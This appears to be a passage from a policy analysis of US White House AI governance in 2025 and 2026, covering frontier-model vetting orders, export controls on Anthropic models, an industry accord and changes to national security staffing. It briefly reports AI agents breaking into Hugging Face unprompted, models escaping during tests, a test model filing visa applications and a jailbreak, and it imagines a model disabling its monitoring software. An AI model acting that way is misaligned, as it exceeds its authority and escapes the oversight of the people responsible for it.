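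Sacks, Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the plan's introduction. Most of the document is about removing regulations, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. But one passage acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that even specialists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness against people who try to trick it. The plan also calls for better ways to evaluate AI systems, and for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

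Researchers worried about loss of control want governments to fund these subjects, so some people in the White House knew of them a year before the escapes of 2026. But the plan justifies the research on the narrower ground that the armed forces cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. It accepts that nobody fully understands these models, but does not argue that people might one day be unable to stop one.

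In December 2025, after several states had passed their own AI laws, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed at preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. A president cannot cancel state laws himself, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked his advisers to draft a single national standard for Congress. Supporters argued that a start-up cannot follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress had not passed a national standard to replace the state laws, so a successful challenge could have left no rules in their place.

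The order also exposed a split among Trump's supporters, between Silicon Valley Republicans and populists. Rozenshtein, Frazier and a colleague discussed it on Lawfare's legal podcast *Scaling Laws*, along with the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which are used to train AI. That decision seems to conflict with a policy built on beating China, but it may reflect a different view of how to win. Sacks has defended such sales as a way to stop Chinese developers from switching to Huawei's chips. The decision shows that officials weighed other things besides the race, or at least that they disagreed about what winning required.

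### Drug approval, a cancelled ceremony and the June order

The change came in spring 2026, after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release risky models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to prove that a product is safe and works before anyone can buy it. Doing the same for AI would have reversed the administration's position that the government had to prove harm before it stepped in. Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

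The draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison implied. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before wider release. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of the heads of the leading AI companies, but he called off the ceremony when some were already on their way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Some anonymous sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave a different reason, that several of the executives could not attend.

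Sacks had called Trump that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. According to Kahn, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would in practice become a licence, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement, which addresses the first concern on paper, but the next president could still rewrite the order. The objections attributed to Sacks concerned the drawbacks of vetting, not whether a model like Mythos could help hackers.

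*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. The paper admits two drawbacks: a company that took part would ship later than one that didn't, and officials who help choose a model's early users gain power over the market. But without an order, it argues, the government would keep making private demands case by case, and a real attack would then lead to rules written in a panic. Rozenshtein has since gone to work for Anthropic, which had supported the voluntary system. His new job does not change the merits of the argument, and events in June supported part of it.

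Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change was that the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), which suggests that the length of access was the sticking point.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process. Treasury, the NSA and CISA first develop the classified cyber tests and set a threshold score. A developer with a strong new model can then ask whether it crosses the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The government and the developer choose those partners together.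 The aim is to let the people defending important systems find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

Every step requires the developer's consent. The order uses compulsion only against criminals, with Trump telling the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The administration is again relying on existing law, and this is the one area where that approach works well.

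The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a biological virus. The test is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a system would probably need to hack its way out of a company's computers before it could cause much trouble elsewhere. But it does not measure whether a model would try to escape.

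Critics attacked the order from both sides. Senator Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that the "voluntary" process would not really be voluntary and that officials would use it to gain control over much more than security. Sacks now defended the order, pointing out that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative website NewsBusters.

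The companies met officials on August 4 to review the detailed framework, which the White House said it would not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called this "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Hiding the tests themselves makes sense, because hackers could learn from published tests what the government can detect, and companies could train their models to pass them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret as well is less clear.

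### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licences, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter imposing one on its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company would need an export licence before any foreigner could use them, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the licence requirement the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

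The concern was misuse. Press reports said another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards that would give anyone who used it the models' full hacking ability. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether. Anthropic promised new filters that would block more hacking tasks but also divert some ordinary coding work to an older model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that nobody explained at the time what had changed the officials' minds.

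Lawyers found the method surprising. Commerce had never treated a model itself as something it could license for export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For years the department had also advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* contrasts the letter with the department's May 2025 announcement that it would scrap Biden's AI export rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February 2026.

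Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to the government's own assessment of the risk. He conceded that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, but said the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy by private letter. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global (2026)).

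Kessler in effect said that companies can volunteer or face an order. Sacks was partly right to worry in May that voluntary vetting would become a licensing requirement, and Frazier and Rozenshtein were partly right to worry that the government would improvise without settled rules. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials early access to a model later that month.

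### The September accord

Trump's tone briefly changed in July. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition for tools to slow development, Semafor reported that he had raised the possibility of further controls. No new controls on development followed. On September 29, he and the heads of the largest AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

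The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of a board of about ten people to watch over the industry.

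Two of the terms are relevant to loss of control. The first has auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes the second, under which the companies will try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the second term covers that incident and was probably written in response to it.

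Under the accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the company they audited, and Trump set no penalty for ignoring them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith and warned that the consequences of such hacks would grow as the models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at Jia's university, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, which he said companies also need to make their models safer. Research does need that freedom, but the accord leaves the companies under the same competitive pressure that weakens Johnson's case for self-regulation.

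### What Trump has said about AI escaping control

Trump's remarks in September 2026 were almost all dismissive. On September 4 he said he was not worried about models getting out of control, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*Трамп заявил, что не боится выхода ИИ из-под контроля*, 2026). A week later, WPLG reported, he said he was concerned about what would happen "if we don't win". After Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump insisted that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, September 14, 2026).

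Within a day he went much further. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called the risks a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", and said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. The guardrail claim is hard to reconcile with calling the risks a hoax, but it is the closest he came to an argument. A president can order a company to switch a model off, as his own Commerce Department in effect showed in June. This only works if he hears about the problem in time and the company still controls the model, and people who fear loss of control doubt that the company would.

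On September 21 Trump mocked people who had predicted that "We'll all be dead" and said that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to the left-leaning site Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The incidents that summer involved software agents breaking into computers, not robots. The next day he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

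He kept to this line on the morning of the accord, saying "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. His government had just agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he played down any wider cooperation. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, given that America was ahead. *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that when a reporter began to challenge him about the "hoax" remark, he abruptly ended the session without answering. It would be unwise to read much into that.

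Trump's later statements about "super intelligence" are harder to interpret because he adopted the phrase as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". He announced at the United Nations that official documents would make the change (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order requiring it, which the White House presented as the start of a new era in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, though the order binds only government agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). On November 6 he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to a celebrity news site (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). On November 29 he was still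 saying that the term would be mandatory in the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*).

In context, the November 6 remark was support for the AI industry and a promise to work with states that wanted more of it. It doesn't show whether he thinks superintelligence in the usual sense is possible or safe. The renaming could also make it harder for officials to explain what the superintelligence ban Sanders wants would cover, because they would have to use the same word for chatbots.

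### Two explanations for the record

One explanation is that the White House came to recognise the danger of cyberattack but still discounts loss of control. The timing fits this, since officials had resisted testing before release for more than a year, then drafted an order within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. The June benchmark covers only cyber ability, and the export controls were a response to a jailbreak. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein presumed that officials had begun to take cyber risk seriously, but wrote only that they "may likewise" have become more aware of biological risk. Trump also treated the idea of AI escaping as a joke or a fraud.

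The other explanation is that the White House understood both dangers and judged the race more important. The Action Plan, which Sacks, Rubio and Kratsios signed, supports this explanation because it admits that these systems are poorly understood and calls for research on controlling them. The argument over the May draft also supports it, because officials knowingly traded some security for speed. Trump's September comments about China can also be read as a judgment that slowing down is the greater risk.

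This second explanation, that the race always came first, is consistent with the export controls, even though the government used them to take two of America's best models off the market for more than two weeks. The controls restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train the next one, and their stated legal purpose included keeping the models from foreign military intelligence services. Limiting use reduces America's lead much less than limiting development does, so an official who cares only about the race could support limits on use and still oppose limits on development.

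Trump's use of the word "hoax" is a bigger problem for the second explanation. Someone who had weighed a danger and found it smaller than another would normally call it unlikely or worth the risk, but Trump denied that it existed. He may not have meant this literally, since he was speaking seven weeks before an election in which AI had become a liability. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. Political language like this is weak evidence of private belief, but none of his public statements show him weighing the two dangers.

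The first explanation fits Trump better, but it fits his advisers less well. Sacks knew the arguments about catastrophe well enough to attack the people who made them, and the drafters of the accord understood that a model might hack a system without being asked to. They seem to have treated this as a fault that companies can find and fix, like a security flaw, rather than an early sign of a problem that companies could become unable to fix. An informed person can hold that view, but nobody in the White House has publicly explained why companies should still be able to fix such faults as models advance.

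The two explanations also lead to different expectations. If officials simply had not recognised the risk of loss of control, a clear demonstration should have moved them as Mythos did. The summer's escapes partly tested this. Trump talked of further controls in July, but by the end of September he had called the danger a hoax and accepted the companies' promises. His defenders can answer that people had stepped in each time, so a calmer view was reasonable. However, the White House had changed policy in response to Mythos before anyone used it in a major attack, while it waited for more proof before acting on loss of control.

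## The National Security Council and the other staff who advise the president on AI

Presidents rarely see the evidence about AI firsthand, so their staff have to notice a danger, find out whether it is real and explain it in a page or two. For decades the National Security Council (NSC) did most of this work on security matters. In Trump's second term a handful of senior officials have done much of it instead, and several have already left.

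### How a warning normally reaches the president

The NSC is formally a committee of the president and senior cabinet members, but people in Washington usually use the name to mean its staff. Julia Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the Trump White House removed her in April 2025. Curlee's *The Purge* (2026) describes a hierarchy of committees that dates from 1989.

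Suppose testers at a nuclear weapons laboratory find that a new AI model can switch off the software that monitors it. They tell the Energy Department, which tells an NSC director, often an official on loan from one of the agencies. A senior director then calls a meeting of assistant secretaries from the departments concerned. The NSA might say whether it can reproduce the result, and the Commerce Department might report what the company already knows. The Pentagon might object that its units were about to start using the model. The group draws up options, such as asking the company to delay the release, keeping the model off government networks or waiting for more tests.

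The deputy heads of the departments review these options and send back any that need more work. Cabinet members discuss the rest in a meeting that the national security adviser chairs. If the matter is important enough, the president then gets a memo listing the options and who supports each one.

A technical warning sent by this route doesn't depend on the testers knowing anyone powerful, and officials who would lose from a decision have to state their objections before the president makes it. Curlee considers reconciling these interests the NSC's most important function. She argues that without it, each department follows its own preferences and the president unknowingly has fewer options. But the route takes time, and each new summary gives someone a chance to cut the detail that made the warning alarming.

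The NSC also needs experienced people. Officials on loan usually stay for one or two years, and Curlee estimates that they take 12 to 18 months to acquire the working knowledge they need. Congress has capped the NSC's professional staff at 200 but has never set a minimum.

### What Biden's advisers believed

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, restored the committee system, which had worked unevenly during Trump's first term. The NSC had 186 policy staff by the end of Biden's term. Critics called it slow and said it pulled too many decisions into the White House.

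Biden's executive order of October 2023 put Sullivan and a deputy chief of staff in charge of drafting a national security memorandum on AI with the departments. Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024. It directed the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities.

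Those last two items are close to loss of control and recursive self-improvement, so the drafters recognised a wider set of dangers than the June 2026 benchmark, which measures only cyber ability. It is less clear how much weight they gave those dangers, because companies could refuse the tests and much of the memorandum was about getting AI into the security agencies faster and keeping America's lead.

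Sullivan said at the National Defense University that day that the government had to prepare for the full range of paths AI might take. In an interview just before he left office in January 2025, he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead. The dangers he listed included many more people having powerful weapons and large job losses, which are mostly problems of misuse and disruption.

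Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in a March 2025 interview that he disliked the term AGI. He wasn't sure that a system able to do almost any human mental task would arrive within about four years, but he expected something like it, with abilities beyond those of people in some fields. He also thought America had to stay ahead because such systems would bring military and intelligence advantages. His view was similar to that of members of Congress such as Ritchie Torres, who want America to reach superintelligence first.

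Tarun Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate under Sullivan and later joined Anthropic to lead its national security policy work. His move suggests he takes seriously the company's expectation that AI will become very powerful, but it is weak evidence of what he believes about catastrophic risk.

### The cuts of 2025

Trump's White House began to dismantle this staff on its third day, January 22, 2025, when it told 160 career officials on loan to the NSC to clear their desks. On April 2, a far-right activist gave Trump a list of supposed enemies inside the administration, and dismissals followed. Those who lost their jobs included Curlee, David Feith and the director of the NSA. Feith, a Republican whom Trump's own team had appointed, was the NSC's senior director for technology, and a warning about AI would normally have gone through his office.

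On May 1 Trump removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who stayed on as secretary of state. Later that month Axios' *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* reported that the two men would cut the council's staff of about 350 roughly in half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. Curlee gives a figure of fewer than 50 for June 2025, but it includes only policy experts, so the two counts are hard to compare.

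The committees also stopped working as before. According to Curlee, new senior directors tried to restart meetings between departments early in 2025, but the chief of staff had the meetings suspended. They could restart only with the personal approval of Stephen Miller, then the homeland security adviser. Regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed. Meanwhile, Miller's Homeland Security Council, whose work included cyber security, became more effective.

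Curlee has a personal stake in this account, but she and the people who made the cuts largely agree on the main facts. One unnamed official told Axios, "We're gutting the Deep State", and the site reported that Trump's White House saw the NSC as full of longtime officials who did not share the president's vision.

The NSC had a marginal role when the White House wrote its AI directives in June 2026. Horizon notes that the council had once been a central point for work on new technologies. The NSC's cyber staff reportedly had no central part in drafting the June executive order, which assigns the council no role. Under NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in the security agencies, the national security adviser reviews several documents before publication, including a joint strategy on AI security. The adviser can catch mistakes at that stage, but the departments have usually settled the larger questions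 by then.

### Cairncross against Bessent

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was an obvious candidate to fill the gap. Congress created it in 2021 to make one person in the White House responsible for cyber policy across the government, and AI that can hack is a problem for nearly every department. But the office has few powers of its own. Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the director's influence depends largely on having the president's confidence.

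Sean Cairncross, who became national cyber director in August 2025, had spent much of his career in Republican politics. At his confirmation hearing he acknowledged to Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, that he had no "technical background in cyber", but pointed to his experience at organisations that hackers had attacked. His admission is much better evidence than the anonymous complaints about him that followed. Chris Inglis, the first director, endorsed him despite his lack of technical background, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

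A coordinator without an engineer's training can rely on staff who have it. Trump's budget kept ONCD at 85 full-time posts but cut its funding by $3 million. Some of the office's AI specialists left in the spring of 2026. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy and senior adviser, left in June and joined OpenAI in October.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Cairncross was too slow. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in May, in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, that the response to Anthropic's Mythos model had set off a turf clash between the two men, and that Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the pace of AI policy. He was worried about the financial system and critical infrastructure. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that by June Cairncross believed Treasury had become too involved, and that the export controls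 on Anthropic had made the quarrel worse.

Nearly everything known about this dispute comes from unnamed sources. In the White House's public response, spokesperson Liz Huston said that Bessent and Cairncross were "working closely together".

Cairncross may not have been simply passive. In May Axios reported that his office was preparing a security framework under which the Pentagon would test AI models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them. ONCD also reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order. It may have moved too slowly for Bessent or wanted something different. Bessent's urgency also reflected his job, since a Treasury secretary would think first of the banks on hearing that a model could break into almost any system.

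Bessent got much of what he wanted. The order put Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. ONCD and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which hold much of the government's cyber expertise, only advise on it. Lawfare found it unclear why Treasury should run the clearinghouse rather than CISA, and suggested Bessent's influence as a possible reason. If so, Treasury got the job because Bessent had pushed hardest, even though the department had little experience of AI policy.

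But neither man was secure in his position. In May, Trump called off the signing of the first draft without warning either of them. David Sacks, by then only an outside adviser, had reportedly urged him to do so.

### Wiles as coordinator

That left Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, to coordinate the process. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* says she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, directing the many departments and agencies involved. Axios wrote in June that she did not usually take part in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts can be true if she managed the people and left the details to them.

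Wiles was a campaign strategist with no claimed expertise in AI, but she listened to Bessent's concerns about Mythos and helped reopen contact with Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. Unnamed senior officials cited by the technology news site TechCentral.ie placed her and Bessent in a middle camp that wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, feared that a model like Mythos would end up in China and wanted tighter restrictions. Both groups were therefore arguing mainly about misuse.

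Unlike an NSC director, a chief of staff can settle a dispute between departments in an afternoon. But the job leaves little time for dangers that develop slowly. An official who worked under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the interview newsletter Statecraft that the chief of staff's "event horizon is like 10 days". A chief of staff on that schedule will pay attention to a model that can already break into banks, but probably not to a danger that might build up over several generations of models, unless someone else on the staff keeps track of it.

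Fewer people were available to do that. Sriram Krishnan, who had worked on AI policy with Sacks, was due to leave by the end of June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council remained and continued their approach, including the campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. The White House therefore still had someone who knew the case against regulation well, but it was losing technical staff at ONCD.

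### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up a more formal arrangement, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026, after the summer's test escapes and the accord with the AI companies. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and had been Director of National Intelligence only since August. The other leaders are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Bessent as members.

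Trump announced that the Force would coordinate federal work to keep America in the lead on AI while protecting the public. He also wanted it to consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. ABC News reported that the Force would answer to Trump and Wiles.

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the leaders agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts and executives. The report will cover cyber security and infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

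The first two subjects are forms of misuse. The third is probably the closest the White House has come to putting loss of control on an official agenda since the research proposals in its 2025 Action Plan. But "control" could easily turn out to mean who may use a model and who pays for damage. In June 2026 Sacks was co-chair of the council, and its members included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They know the industry well, but some of them would lose money if the government slowed it down.

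The Force has also begun dealing directly with the companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The White House says, however, that they discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, likewise describes the Force as trying to get companies to behave responsibly using existing laws.

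The reporting system could do some of what the NSC's lower committees used to do, because it gives people with technical evidence a regular way to send it upwards. But the warnings come from companies, which decide what to report. An agency scientist who disagrees with a company's account would still need someone in the White House to take up the case.

Clayton is also head of intelligence, which lets him see classified evidence that most officials cannot and take it straight to the president. Intelligence chiefs normally report what is happening and leave policy to others, so that nobody is tempted to make the evidence fit a decision, but Clayton now does both. People familiar with his work assessed him mostly favorably in October, but he had been running the Force for only two weeks by then.

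### Miller takes over

Trump announced on November 6, 2026, three days after the Republicans lost Congress, that Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff from the following Monday. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) attributes her departure to the defeat, for which its unnamed sources said Trump blamed her. On October 16 he had said there was "zero chance" of replacing her. Wiles had coordinated AI policy, but the reported reasons for her departure did not concern AI.

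As chief of staff, Miller now has the Force reporting to him. The June order also includes the chief of staff in the process of deciding which systems count as covered frontier models. Miller could block meetings between departments in 2025, and he now runs the whole White House staff. Accounts of his appointment dealt mainly with immigration and the war in Iran, so they are a poor guide to his views on AI risk.

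Cairncross left less than two weeks after Miller took over, and accounts of his exit conflict. On November 19, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* that, according to two sources, he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for Republicans to confirm a successor. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) reports both this account and a later one from two White House officials, who said Miller had pushed him out. One said he "lacked the strong cyber credentials" for the job. All these sources are anonymous. In *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, Matishak (2026) reported that the White House confirmed only that he was leaving.

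If the second version is right, one of Miller's first moves in this field was to demand more expertise, which critics of the 2025 purge would not have predicted. But given the timing, officials may have wanted someone to blame. The country had just had a run of technology failures, including a nationwide halt to air traffic and trouble on the NSA's classified network, though officials said they had no sign of a coordinated cyberattack.

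Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the new cyber director. She has nearly two decades of experience in technology, much of it at large companies such as Unilever and Siemens. That experience should help her secure networks, but it is weaker evidence that she can judge a frontier model. Clayton will run ONCD until the Senate confirms Davies, who will be his senior adviser in the meantime, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross were supposed to co-lead the Force's working group on the September accord, so for now Clayton holds both positions.

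*Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) calls the result a leadership vacuum. It might be fairer to say that one man now has a great deal of responsibility. Clayton recognises misuse as a risk, since he said in a Fox News interview on November 22 that AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools.

### Whether a small NSC is worse

Officials who defended the 2025 cuts argued that the committees wasted time. They told Axios that after Trump decided to lift sanctions on Syria, cabinet members had their deputies carry out his order without first sending it up through several layers of meetings. One official conceded that an administration whose agencies were always "involved in turf wars" might need the old process, but said Trump's team got along too well to need it.

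The events of 2026 support part of this. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic revealed Mythos, faster than any committee would have acted. Trusted officials can also give a president unwelcome news in a few minutes, while a warning from a laboratory may take weeks to reach an agenda. But the claim about turf wars now looks weak. If the anonymous accounts are even roughly accurate, Bessent and Cairncross fought over AI for months, and the White House had no working committee to settle the dispute. The small group was not always quick either, as the twelve-day delay to the June order showed.

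The export controls on Anthropic best show the trade-off between speed and review. Amazon took its concerns about the company's models to Bessent, and the Commerce Department soon imposed the controls without a formal review by other departments. A meeting of assistant secretaries might well have asked beforehand whether Anthropic could separate foreign users from American ones, but it might also have spent two weeks on the question while the jailbreak remained unfixed.

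Curlee's argument about lost knowledge is harder to test in the case of AI. Her strongest examples are tariffs and the war in Iran, where she says the White House failed to plan for consequences that specialists had foreseen. Nobody has shown that a missing NSC expert changed any particular AI decision. Advisers can still learn about a model from CAISI, the NSA or the company that built it. A larger staff would not have made Trump share Buchanan's expectations, and testing was also voluntary under Biden, who had a larger staff.

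The small group seems weakest on dangers that no department is responsible for. Bessent had a reason to raise the threat to banks, and Hegseth and Michael had a reason to raise the threat from China. No senior official had a similar reason to raise loss of control, at least until "model control" appeared on the Force's list in October. Under Biden, NSC staff helped add the risk of models acting on their own to the government's testing plans, although no cabinet member's department depended on it. The small group's weakness may partly explain why Trump's White House reacted much faster to hacking than to the summer's escapes, though Trump's own view of the danger probably mattered more.

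Departures also do more harm to a small group. Between March and November 2026, Sacks, Krishnan, Lind, Wiles and Cairncross left their White House posts or announced that they would. Career staff used to preserve some knowledge even when the president changed, and Trump kept about 50 Obama officials at the NSC in 2017. If Clayton left before the Senate confirmed Davies, the president would lose the head of intelligence, the chair of the AI task force and the acting cyber director on the same day.

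## How the national security agencies see frontier AI

Much of what the president's advisers know about a particular model comes from the security agencies. Each agency exists to deal with certain threats, and its staff tend to treat frontier AI as a new form of one of them. This helps them spot that kind of danger early, but there may be nobody looking for dangers that fall outside every agency's job.

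### What each agency looks for

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects America's classified networks. Its staff see a frontier model as both a possible hacking tool and something a foreign spy might steal. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands the military's cyber forces. The agency wants access to "all" AI models, a top official said in an article published in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Its deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary tests.

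That summer the NSA gained a more urgent reason to look at frontier AI. Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time, and AI was getting much better at mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects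 the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat, and the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

VandeHei names no sources for his account of the private talks. If it is right, officials asked American companies to stop a line of research, so the White House has gone beyond limiting the use of finished models. Officials seem willing to slow development when the danger is specific and the NSA understands it. The danger in this case was misuse, so the episode is weak evidence that they would ask for a pause over loss of control.

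The Pentagon's staff worry about fighting an enemy with better technology, so from their point of view adopting AI too slowly is a danger. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the Defense Intelligence Agency, put AI first in a list of technologies that are changing the nature of conflict as America's adversaries modernise their forces. The staff also worry about depending on a tool that stops working in the middle of a war.

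In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in the security agencies, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI systems, uses and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The summer's test escapes fell outside that task because they began at American companies, although Jay Clayton can now pursue such cases as head of the president's AI task force. The CIA also analyses foreign technology, but Horizon notes that neither June directive gave it a specific role.

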